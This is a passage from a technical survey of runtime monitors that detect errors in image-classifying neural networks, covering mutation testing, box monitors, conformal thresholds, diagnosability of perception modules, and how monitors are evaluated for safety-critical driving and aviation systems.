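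The choice of change matters a lot. Ma and colleagues tested feature squeezing, an earlier method that reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths it. On CIFAR-10, it caught 98% to 100% of the examples from some attacks but only 21% of those from another, which makes small changes to many pixels. Kalita and Singh's consistency check, described in the first section, similarly did better than softmax confidence on attacked images but worse on clean ones.

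Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, changed the network and left the image alone. They created "mutants" of a network, for example by reversing whether a few randomly chosen neurons were active, and kept those with at least 90% of the original accuracy. The label change rate of an input x is

ς(x) = |{fᵢ ∈ F : fᵢ(x) ≠ f(x)}| / |F|,

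where f is the original network and F is the set of mutants. If 60 of 500 mutants give a different label, the rate is 12%. The table shows average rates for ordinary test images that the original network classified correctly or incorrectly.

| Images | Neurons changed | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1% | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| Digits | 5% | 3.9% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 18.0% |
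| CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 7.3% | 39.8% |

Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. Changing the network moves the boundary slightly, so inputs near it are more likely to change class. This suggests that the test will miss an error when the image lies far inside the region of the wrong class, because most mutants will misclassify it in the same way.

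Running 500 mutants on every image would take a lot of computation, so the monitor runs them one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. It detected 96.4% of adversarial samples on digits, using an average of 74 mutants, and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, using an average of 86. In this paper, "adversarial" also covers ordinary errors. Even with early stopping, each check takes dozens of times as much computation as the original answer.

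### The spectrum of activations

A correct answer may also develop more smoothly from layer to layer. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, treated activations at five points in an image network as signals and calculated their spectra, which describe how much of a signal varies slowly and how much varies rapidly. The difference between the spectra at two successive points is the spectral drift,

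Dₖ = ‖F(Aₖ) − F(Aₖ₊₁)‖₂,

where Aₖ is the set of activations at point k and F is a short-time Fourier transform, which calculates the spectrum of each short stretch of a signal.

On CIFAR-10, average drift was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. The difference is statistically significant over 10,000 images, but drift is little help in judging whether the answer for any single image is wrong. If drift is normally distributed, using it alone to detect wrong answers would give an AUROC of only about 0.54.

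The full detector adds other descriptions of the signals and trains a small network on examples of failure. Its AUROC was 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962 in three runs with different random starting values, so the second run did no better than guessing. Removing the Fourier features from the first run raised its score to 0.958, which is evidence against the idea that spectral drift explains the good results. The detector scored 0.519 with a smaller network, ResNet-18.

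The comparison also has problems. Softmax confidence scored 0.505, although Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100, so the evaluation is probably faulty. Arunan J also took failures for both training and evaluation from the validation set, and the paper does not explain how the two were kept apart. The detector's two high scores are weak evidence until it is tested on separate data.

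### When the layers agree on a wrong answer

Xiao and colleagues' experiment on clothing images directly tests the assumption behind layer comparison. They let all the layers of VGG-16 vote, without the step that cancels or adds alarms. At least half of the layers disagreed with the network on 230 of its 9,375 correct answers (2.5%) and 209 of its 625 wrong ones (33%). Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but in two thirds of the errors most layers agreed with the wrong answer. Choosing the layers with validation images raised the number of errors caught to 317 but still missed 308. For instance, a shirt that looks like a coat in both outline and detail may be classified as a coat at every layer.

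The layers also disagree more on correct answers when there are many similar classes. For a 20-layer network, SelfChecker's vote, again without the correction step, flagged 3.5% of correct answers on the clothing images and 13.4% on CIFAR-100.

Layers that reveal an error often don't contain the right answer in a usable form. On the clothing images, SelfChecker raised 376 correct alarms and 91 false ones for the 20-layer network. Replacing the flagged answers with SelfChecker's suggestions raised accuracy from 92.74% to 92.80%, a net gain of six images out of 10,000. Since each false alarm replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the suggestions must have corrected 97 errors, about a quarter of the errors flagged. On CIFAR-100, following the suggestions reduced accuracy by about 0.65 percentage points.

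### Replication and larger networks

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues repeated SelfChecker's test on the only network its developers had released, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2.9 million parameters. SelfChecker caught 64.0% of errors and flagged 3.0% of correct answers, close to the original 61.9% and 2.0%. Pinconschi and colleagues left out DISSECTOR, noting that building its sub-models takes a lot of manual work.

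SelfChecker crashed on tables of bank, credit, housing and medical data until the researchers changed its density calculation. The results after that change are hard to interpret because the counts for SelfChecker imply 538 errors for each of the 12 bank models, while the paper elsewhere lists only about 200 for ten of them.

The same study tested two alternatives, Prophecy and DeepInfer. Prophecy learns rules for each layer that separate right answers from wrong ones, then combines the layers' votes. It caught only 4.9% of errors on CIFAR-10, probably because the network made few mistakes on the training data. When trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it caught 74.0% of errors but flagged 17.9% of correct answers. DeepInfer works backwards from the output to calculate conditions that an input should meet. Pinconschi and colleagues adapted it to images and ranked it best on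 average, but they seem to have swapped its counts of correct and false alarms. They list 3,938 correct alarms on CIFAR-10, where the network made only 1,955 errors. If so, DeepInfer caught 76% of errors and flagged 49% of correct answers.

None of these studies tested a large transformer, the type of network behind current language models. SelfChecker would be difficult to scale up in its original form. Preparing it for the small CIFAR-10 classifier took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory. For each class, it also tries every combination of layers, about a million for 20 layers and more than 10¹⁵ for 50. DISSECTOR and NIC avoid this search, and both were tested on ImageNet, but NIC's results there cover only attacks. Work on language models has mostly used other ways of reading internal signals, which a later section describes.

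## 2020 to 2026: what can be proved about a monitor

An experiment measures how often a monitor is right on one collection of images, and that rate may not hold on another, whereas a proof can cover every input that meets its assumptions. However, existing proofs about monitors usually establish something narrower than what engineers want most, a guarantee that the monitor catches the network's errors.

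### What follows from a stored record

Henzinger and colleagues prove that a box monitor, which stores the range of each neuron's activations in training, always accepts the network's prediction for an input whose activations it recorded. This is because the network produces the same activations whenever it receives the same input, and the box by definition encloses all the recorded activations. The argument also works for several boxes per class and for on-off patterns, because enlarging a set of patterns never removes a stored one.

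This is why the monitor flags only activations outside the record. Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes their on-off monitor easier to certify for safety-critical use than a statistical detector.

But accepting every training input doesn't make a monitor useful, because a monitor that accepts everything does this too. A monitor can flag a correct answer, because the training images rarely include every form that a familiar object can take. It can also accept a wrong answer, because an unknown object can produce activations that happen to fall inside the box.

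Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger result for a record that has "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it. A monitor with such a record flags only wrong answers. If the network classifies a new image correctly, adding the image would not enlarge the record, so the image's activations are already inside it and the monitor does not flag the answer.

Convergence is a very strong assumption because it covers every possible image of the known classes, including images nobody has taken. No finite test can confirm it. Misses are still possible with a converged record, and a very large record can allow more of them.

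Basic statistics is enough to prove a weaker bound on false alarms. Suppose engineers build one box from *n* correctly classified images of a class, and the next such image comes from the same source. For any one neuron, the chance that the new image produces an activation above the previous maximum is at most 1/(n + 1), and the same bound applies to an activation below the previous minimum. With 84 neurons and 6,000 images, the chance that at least one neuron leaves its range is therefore at most 168/6,001, or about 2.8%. This holds only if the network did not train on the images used to build the box, because training may make its activations on them systematically different.

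### Allowing for small changes in the input

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a monitor for a network that steered a vehicle around a laboratory race track. Slight changes, such as in the daylight, could cause false alarms. For each training image, Cheng therefore recorded a range for each neuron instead of a single value, covering everything the neuron could output if the image changed slightly.

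Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), and a training image gives x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, so the neuron outputs 0.6. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. A box monitor then records the interval from 0.3 to 0.9. An on-off monitor with a threshold of zero records a 1, because every output in that interval is above zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron could be on or off, so the monitor accepts either 0 or 1.

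Cheng proves that if the monitor raises an alarm, no training input lies within the permitted change Δ of the new input. If one did, the range calculated for that training input would include the new input's activations, and the monitor would have accepted them.

On the race track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of inputs, and the new construction reduced this to 0.125%. At ten frames per second, that would mean one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. The new monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one.

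The ranges can be much wider than necessary because Cheng's program calculates them layer by layer and ignores relationships between neurons. If two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the program would calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess can grow from layer to layer. Engineers can reduce it by applying the permitted change to a later layer instead of the image, but it is then harder to say which changes in the scene the proof covers. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few warnings, and overly wide ranges are one possible reason.

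The proof limits false alarms, but it also rules out some useful ones. An attacker may be able to change a network's answer by altering every pixel of a training image by less than Δ. If the record in Cheng's monitor covers changes to the pixels, the monitor will always accept the altered image. A monitor with a separate record for each class could still flag it, because the predicted class has changed.

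### Proving that the later layers are safe

Boxes can also support a guarantee against misses for one specified kind of error. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, wanted to prove that a driving network would never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. A network that processes images can have millions of neurons, too many for a solver to analyse. It is also practically impossible to write a formula over pixels that describes all images of a road bending right.

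The researchers therefore analysed only the layers after a watched layer near the output. They also trained a small classifier, called a characterizer, to tell from the watched layer whether the road bends right. The method has three steps:

1. Record a box around the watched layer's activations for all the training images.
2. Use a solver to search the whole box for a vector that makes the characterizer report a right-hand bend and the later layers suggest steering far left.
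3. If the solver proves that there is no such vector, deploy the network with a monitor that flags any input whose activations leave the box.

Engineers call this assume-guarantee verification, because the proof assumes that the activations stay in the box and the monitor checks that assumption. For any image of a right-hand bend that the characterizer recognises, either the activations are outside the box and the monitor raises an alarm, or they are inside and the solver has already ruled out the dangerous output. The monitor therefore can't miss this error, although the system must still respond safely to the alarm.

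The shape of the recorded region affects what can be proved. Suppose the steering output is 2a − b, where *a* and *b* are activations in the watched layer and a negative result means left. If *a* was between 0.3 and 0.5 in training and *b* between 0.1 and 0.4, the output is at least 0.2 inside that box, so the network never steers left there. If *a* could be as low as 0.1, the minimum would be −0.2 and the proof would fail. But if *a* was also never smaller than *b* in training, the monitor can check that too. The output equals a + (a − b), so it is then at least 0.1 and the proof succeeds. Cheng and colleagues found that boxes were often too coarse, so in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

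They applied the method to an Audi network that calculates the next point for a car to drive towards, trained on data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They could prove that on a right-hand bend the network would not suggest steering far left, but not that it would never suggest driving straight on, which would also take the car off the road. They suspected that the second proof failed mainly because of the network itself.

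The proof also depends on the characterizer. If it fails to recognise a right-hand bend, the solver has not covered that case. When this happens for a share γ of all inputs, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. For some conditions, such as the presence of vehicles in adjacent lanes, the characterizer did little better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to layers near the output discarding information that the network doesn't need for steering.

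Widening the box, as in Cheng's robust construction, prevents false alarms but gives the solver more vectors to rule out, so the proof of this guarantee may fail.

### Identifying the faulty module

In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), Antonante, Spivak and Carlone studied how many faulty modules engineers can identify by comparing the modules' outputs. They adapted a model originally developed for groups of processors. Each module tests some of the others and reports "pass" or "fail". Reports from healthy modules are always correct, but those from faulty modules may be wrong. A system is *t*-diagnosable if the reports always identify all the faulty modules when there are at most *t* of them.

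Two modules that test each other are not even 1-diagnosable. If A is faulty, B reports "fail", and A may report "fail" too. The same two reports can occur if B is faulty, so an engineer who sees them cannot tell which module is faulty.

When three modules all test one another and exactly one is faulty, their reports always identify it. If A is faulty, B and C report each other healthy. If either B or C were the only faulty module, the other would have reported it, so the fault must be in A. But if A and B are both faulty, they may report each other healthy and C faulty, while C reports both of them faulty. The same reports can occur if C alone is faulty, so a majority vote would wrongly identify C as the faulty module.

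In general, identifying *t* faulty modules takes at least 2*t* + 1 modules. Suppose there are only 2*t*, split into two groups of *t*, and every module passes the members of its own group and fails those of the other. Either group could be the faulty one, so the reports can't identify the faulty modules.

To identify *t* faults, a system needs enough tests as well as enough modules. At least *t* other modules must test each module, and the tests must also meet a condition on how they connect groups of modules. Five modules could in principle identify two faults, but if they form a ring in which each tests only the next, the system is 1-diagnosable. In Antonante and colleagues' example of a system that works out a car's position, the 11 modules would be enough to identify five faults, but the available tests could identify only one.

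Tests across time can raise the number of identifiable faults. For three modules that report 100 times per second, adding tests that connect three successive moments raised it from one to three. But this model counts a module separately at each moment, so a module that stays broken through all three counts as three faults. The gain is therefore greater for brief faults than for lasting ones.

In practice, the weak point is the assumption that tests involving healthy modules are reliable. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), a later study from the same group, examined obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which combines a camera, a lidar, a radar and a module that merges their results. The study used 18 tests, each comparing two sets of detected obstacles. It defines a fault as a specific problem, such as a missed obstacle in the camera's output, so one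 module can have several. The number of faults that the tests can always identify depends on what one assumes about the tests.

| If something a test checks is faulty, the test | Identifiable faults |
|---|---|
| Always fails | 5 |
| Always fails, unless everything it checks is faulty | 3 |
| May pass or fail | 0 |

The last assumption is the easiest to satisfy, and the study used it for its own rule-based method of finding faults. In simulated tests, the method got 91% of the individual fault labels right, but the theorem did not guarantee any of that accuracy.

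One simulation shows how a test that looks reliable can fail. A deer crosses the road, and the radar detects it while the camera does not, so the comparison reveals a fault 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needs only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer leaves the radar's field of view, and for a few metres both the camera and the lidar miss it. The two outputs agree, so every test passes and the alarm stops until the radar detects the deer again.

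For tests that fail with some probability, the study offers a statistical bound instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected number of wrong fault labels per case is at most

ĥ + N √(ln(2/δ) / 2m),

where ĥ is the average number of mistakes on *m* labelled cases and N is the number of possible faults. Apollo had 16 possible faults, and the test set contained 165 cases. For 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 1.7 mistakes per case, so the bound is loose. It also assumes independent cases, whereas the study recorded a new case every 0.3 seconds during the same simulated drives.

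### Setting a threshold with a known false-alarm rate

Conformal prediction can set a threshold for any monitor that produces a score, without assuming a particular distribution of scores. Suppose a higher score means a more suspicious output, and engineers have the scores of 99 outputs they know to be correct. To limit false alarms to 5%, they set the threshold at the 95th smallest score and raise an alarm for anything above it.

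The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old scores and the new one is equally likely. If the new output is also correct and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that for *n* scores and a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

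Guaranteeing a very low false-alarm rate requires a lot of data. A target of 5% requires at least 19 scores, and a target of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. With fewer, the formula gives a rank that doesn't exist, and the only way to guarantee the target is never to raise an alarm.

The guarantee holds even if the score is useless. A monitor that assigns random scores will flag 5% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. Angelopoulos and Bates likewise note that the usefulness of prediction sets, the method's more common application, depends mostly on the choice of score.

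The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. The share of ordinary inputs that the monitor accepts varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with parameters K and N + 1 − K, where N is the number of scores and K is the rank of the threshold. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on control systems that uses such a threshold to detect unusual inputs, gives this distribution. For 99 scores and rank 95, the actual false-alarm rate has a 90% chance of lying between about 2% and 9%. For 999 scores and rank 950, the range is 3.9% to 6.2%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same distribution and warns that small calibration sets can give results far from the average.

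### Bounding misses

None of this limits misses, because the calibration scores come only from correct outputs. To bound misses, engineers need recorded failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied the ranking argument to a system that warns drivers of dangerous situations. A program predicted how nearby vehicles would move, and the score was the predicted distance to them, adjusted for direction, so a low score meant danger.

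Suppose engineers have the scores of 19 situations that turned out to be unsafe, and the monitor raises no alarm only if a new score is higher than all of them. If the new situation is also unsafe, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. Luo and colleagues use a slightly more cautious rule that needs more than 19 unsafe cases to guarantee the same 5% limit, and they recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low. In many of their tests on driving data and robotic grasping, fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered an alarm.

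A monitor based on too few examples of failure is almost useless, because it must raise many false alarms to avoid missing failures. Luo and colleagues prove that with *T* unsafe cases, a method that uses only the order of the scores and misses at most a share ε of unsafe situations must raise false alarms in at least 1 − (1 + *T*)ε of safe situations. With nine unsafe cases and a 5% limit on misses, it must raise false alarms in at least half of safe situations.

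The paper also compares its method with a conventional guarantee, which limits the miss rate of one particular monitor with high confidence. Its formula for that guarantee requires about 600 unsafe cases for a miss rate of 5% and 95% confidence. This exaggerates the difference between the two guarantees, because 59 independent unsafe cases are enough if the monitor stays silent only above the highest of their scores. There is then a 95% chance that its miss rate is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is less than 0.05. With 19 cases, the miss rate averages 5%, but a particular monitor's would exceed 5% about 38% of the time. The stronger guarantee therefore takes about three times as many unsafe cases and causes more false alarms.

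A monitor's misses may also cluster. If 5% of dangerous situations happen in fog, the monitor could miss all of them and still meet the target. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for the operator of a large fleet, where many warnings could fail at once. They found little correlation between failures in their two driving datasets.

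Failures are easier to collect when a computer can calculate the ground truth. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, trained networks to predict whether a modelled system, such as a spiking neuron, could reach an unsafe state within a given time. A slower program supplied the correct answers for training and validation. For each prediction, the monitor calculated two conformal measures of uncertainty, and a second classifier learned from them which predictions to reject. The second classifier recognised all the errors in five of six case studies. This result is experimental, and no theorem guarantees that the classifier will catch every error.

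### When conditions change

Conformal thresholds lose their guarantee when new data differ from the calibration data. Suppose the scores of correct outputs are normally distributed and engineers set the threshold in daylight for a false-alarm rate of 5%. If darkness raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 26%. If a change instead moves the scores of unsafe situations one standard deviation towards the safe side, a 5% miss rate can likewise rise to 26%. Engineers would not see this increase in the monitor's output, because a miss produces no alarm.

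A bound on false alarms remains valid for familiar inputs even if the network also receives inputs unlike any it has encountered. But a bound on misses holds only if future failures resemble past ones, so it does not cover new kinds of failure.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 99 calibration frames from one drive are a poor guide to the next drive. Luo and colleagues suggest taking the frames from different, randomly chosen scenes. Each frame of a new random scene is then exchangeable with the calibration frames, even though the frames within that scene resemble one another.

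After a lasting change, engineers can collect new data and set the threshold again. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. That may be true in a simulator or for failed grasps in a warehouse, but a monitor for near-collisions on public roads would have to operate without a valid bound while the new examples accumulate.

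## 2022 to 2026: do monitors catch the network's errors?

Many of the monitors described so far scored best on tests of separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is the wrong test, because safety depends on catching wrong answers. They distinguished out-of-distribution detection from out-of-model-scope detection, the task of finding inputs that the network gets wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data.

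Out-of-distribution detection and out-of-model-scope detection differ in how researchers grade a monitor. They can use the same monitor and the same images for both tests and change only the labels. A flag is right in out-of-distribution detection if the image came from the unfamiliar set, and in out-of-model-scope detection if the network's answer was wrong. Researchers can produce the out-of-model-scope labels in the same way as for a failure predictor.

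### Familiar errors and unfamiliar successes

A monitor that flags only unfamiliar inputs raises a false alarm when the network answers one correctly, and it misses any error the network makes on a familiar input.

Guérin and colleagues illustrated both mismatches by brightening the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps. The network's accuracy fell from 0.937 on the original images to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379. It still recognised one cat at the highest brightness, but misclassified a frog in an unaltered photograph.

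We can use these accuracies to calculate how well a detector with a perfect out-of-distribution score would find errors. Suppose a test contains 10,000 original images and 10,000 brightened ones, and the detector flags every brightened image and none of the originals.

| Brightness factor | Network accuracy on brightened images | Recall for errors | Precision for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
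| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a factor of 2, four in five flags are false alarms, and the detector still misses a quarter of the errors.

It is also hard to say at which factor the images become unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues cite research showing that even ordinary test images lie outside the region spanned by the training images, which leaves only the training images as clearly familiar. Asking people to pick out the unfamiliar images doesn't solve the problem, because a network may struggle with different images than people do. A clearer definition would count a set of images as unfamiliar if the network's accuracy on it fell below a chosen level. Because this definition applies to a whole set, it could reveal a decline over time but wouldn't help to judge a single image.

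### Results from 27 test sets

To measure how much this matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues used three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with classes the network was not trained on, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with images altered by attacks. They tested two network designs on these 27 pairings, which gave 54 combinations.

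A simulated perfect out-of-distribution detector missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors when the unfamiliar images showed new classes. It missed a larger share when the images were altered or attacked, and many of its flags on those images were false alarms.

Even these results overstate the detector's usefulness, because the tests contained so many unfamiliar images. If a network that is right on 93.7% of familiar images receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 images of new classes, it makes 630 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new classes, and the perfect detector catches 94% of the total. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs show new classes, the network makes 100 errors on those and about 624 on the other 9,900, and the same detector catches just 14% of the total.

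Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. One used boxes and another used the distance from each class's typical activations. The other four used softmax confidence or the energy score, both calculated from the logits, with and without capping unusually high activations. Boxes clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unfamiliar images. Capping activations also had a clearer benefit when the monitors had to find errors. A researcher who chose a monitor by its out-of-distribution score could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. The comparison somewhat favored the five monitors that need a threshold, because each used the threshold that gave it the best F1 score.

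The same argument applies to what should go into a monitor's record. If the aim is to catch errors, training images that the network misclassifies are poor examples of safe behaviour. There may be very few of them (one CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images), but they often lie far from the rest of their class, and a single outlier can stretch a box. Leaving them out takes almost no effort, and it raised the average recall of a simple box monitor slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68.

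### When an unfamiliar input deserves a flag anyway

Detecting new classes remains useful. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network learned from street scenes with no category for dogs. Any class the network assigns to the dog's pixels will be wrong, so flagging them is always justified. They add that the system's response should not depend on a better classification. Guérin and colleagues accept this point and recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of error detection.

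Out-of-distribution tests are also convenient. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) suggests verifying a monitor by checking that it recognises artificially altered data, which is easier than measuring the network's accuracy on every plausible input. This check can confirm that the monitor works as designed, but a monitor could pass it and still have a precision of 20%, as in the brightness example.

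For a whole machine, detecting the network's errors may not be the right goal either. Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that an unfamiliar input does not necessarily cause a system to violate its safety requirements, and propose monitoring safety directly. Researchers still use the older test, as Yahiaoui and colleagues did in 2026.

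### Thresholds for threats that nobody foresaw

AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but a deployed monitor does. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, investigated whether a threshold still works against a threat that was not considered when it was set. They applied four kinds of monitor to six networks, giving 24 monitors, and used nine threats for each: new classes, altered images and attacks, as in the experiment by Guérin and colleagues. For each threat, they set the threshold using four different collections of data:

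- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of that threat;
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats;
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

They then tested the monitor on new ordinary images and new examples of the threat, and graded it on the network's errors.

Thresholds worked best when Dang and colleagues set them using ordinary images and examples of the threat used in the test. Adding examples of the other eight threats made the results worse. Once those eight were included, adding the tested threat made no significant difference. The study suggests that engineers who don't know which threat to expect should use ordinary images alone.

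More varied examples don't help. Dang and colleagues examined one case in detail and found that the extra threats spread out the monitor's scores. A nearly invisible attack can cause an error with an ordinary score, and a heavily altered image that the network classifies correctly can have a suspicious score. A threshold that works for the mixture may therefore not work well for any single threat.

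This is a problem for monitoring because engineers who have examples of a threat would normally train the network on them, so they need the monitor most for threats they have no examples of. Dang and colleagues also point out that several earlier studies tuned their monitors on part of the test data, which amounts to knowing the threat in advance. Those studies' results are probably too optimistic, but it is hard to say by how much because Dang and colleagues compared the approaches mainly by average rank.

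The measure used to choose a threshold also matters. Dang and colleagues first used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments this produced a monitor that rejected every test image. When most of the tuning examples are errors, such a monitor can have a higher F1 than a far more useful one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 examples are errors. A monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95, while one that catches 80% of the errors and flags only 10% of the correct answers has an F1 of 0.88.

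One remedy is to use the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct answers accepted. It is 0 for the monitor that flags everything and 0.85 for the more useful one. Another is to repeat examples from the smaller group before calculating F1. In the experiments, repeating examples led to monitors that caught more errors but raised more false alarms than those tuned with the g-mean. With thresholds set on ordinary images alone, the g-mean was the better choice. Many papers instead set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct answers. Thresholds set this way caught fewer errors than those chosen with the g-mean, and gave a worse balance between errors caught and correct answers accepted.

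Attackers can also adapt to a monitor. *TERMon* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI in small devices, notes that many detectors worked against ordinary attacks but failed when the attacker knew how they made decisions.

### Automated comparison

Testing many monitors on a new network takes a lot of work. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that automates this and includes 19 monitors, nine datasets and 15 trained networks. A user supplies a network and its ordinary data and can specify a goal, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. The tool tries different settings for each monitor and reports results separately for each kind of unfamiliar image, because an average can hide a serious weakness.

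The table shows the AUROC of five of the monitors for a network that classifies handwritten digits. GradNorm uses gradients, MDS uses the distance from each class's typical activations, and MaxLogit uses the highest logit.

| Unfamiliar images | GradNorm | MDS | Energy | MaxLogit | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Contrast increased | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
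| Colours inverted | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Rotated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Japanese characters | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

GradNorm was the best monitor for detecting noise, but its AUROC for inverted digits was 0 because it scored them as more familiar than ordinary digits.

The differences between Energy and MaxLogit in the table are probably mistakes. The energy score is a smoothed version of the highest logit, so the two should perform almost identically. Instead, their values add up to 1 in every row, as they would if the tool had reversed one of the scores. Whether or not it did, no monitor was best for every kind of image.

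Monitizer can tune a monitor for a particular kind of unfamiliar image, but this assumes the user knows which kind to expect, which Dang and colleagues considered unrealistic for safety-critical systems. It also mostly measures out-of-distribution detection. It has a category for wrong predictions, following a suggestion by Guérin and colleagues, but the images in that category come from an attack, so they don't represent the network's ordinary errors.

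### Estimating the error rate instead of judging each answer

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, likewise found that the best detector depends on the data. They tested six detectors on five image collections, each with pictures from different sources or settings. Balanced accuracy for recognising a change of source or setting ranged from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.90. Softmax confidence reached 0.90 for objects photographed in different surroundings but 0.52 for a collection that included art and clip art, where the best detector reached 0.61.

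How well a detector that flags unfamiliar images would find errors depends on how much the change in images harms the network. On pictures from wildlife cameras, a network's accuracy was 91% for familiar cameras and 31% for unfamiliar ones, so it got most images from unfamiliar cameras wrong. A network that outlines growths in colonoscopy images was right on 87% of familiar images and on 71% and 74% of those from two other sources, so flagging everything from those two sources would mostly produce false alarms. On a third source, the network was right on only 33% of images.

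Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues therefore used detectors for a different purpose, which was to estimate the network's accuracy over a period of operation. If a detector flags a share *t* of recent inputs, the estimated share of unfamiliar inputs is

p = (t − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1),

where TPR is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags and TNR is the share of familiar inputs that it accepts. Suppose both are 0.9 and the detector flags 18% of inputs. The estimate is then (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8, or 10%. For the wildlife cameras, the network's estimated accuracy would be 0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 31%, or 85%.

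In simulated deployments, such estimates were typically within 0.01 to 0.1 of the true accuracy. They require a reasonably good detector and examples of the unfamiliar data the network will receive. An estimate based on the two easier colonoscopy sources would be far too high if images started arriving from the third. The method can also assign a cost to each outcome, such as a missed error or a needless intervention, to calculate the expected cost of running the system. But it does not identify which answers are wrong, so it can't replace a monitor that has to stop a car or an aircraft in time.

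### Safety gained and availability lost

Guérin and several co-authors also proposed measures in 2022 of how much a monitor helps and harms a system. Dario and colleagues use a simple version with three measures, each a share of all inputs. Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. For the monitor in the first section's table of 10,000 predictions, safety gain is 1.6%, residual hazard is 0.4% and availability cost is 4.9%.

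Dario and colleagues applied the measures to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or reported a false one, which happened in 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated images. They tested three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and angles against the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is specified to work. The second checked four properties of the image, including brightness, and the third drew boxes around the network's activations. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

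| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

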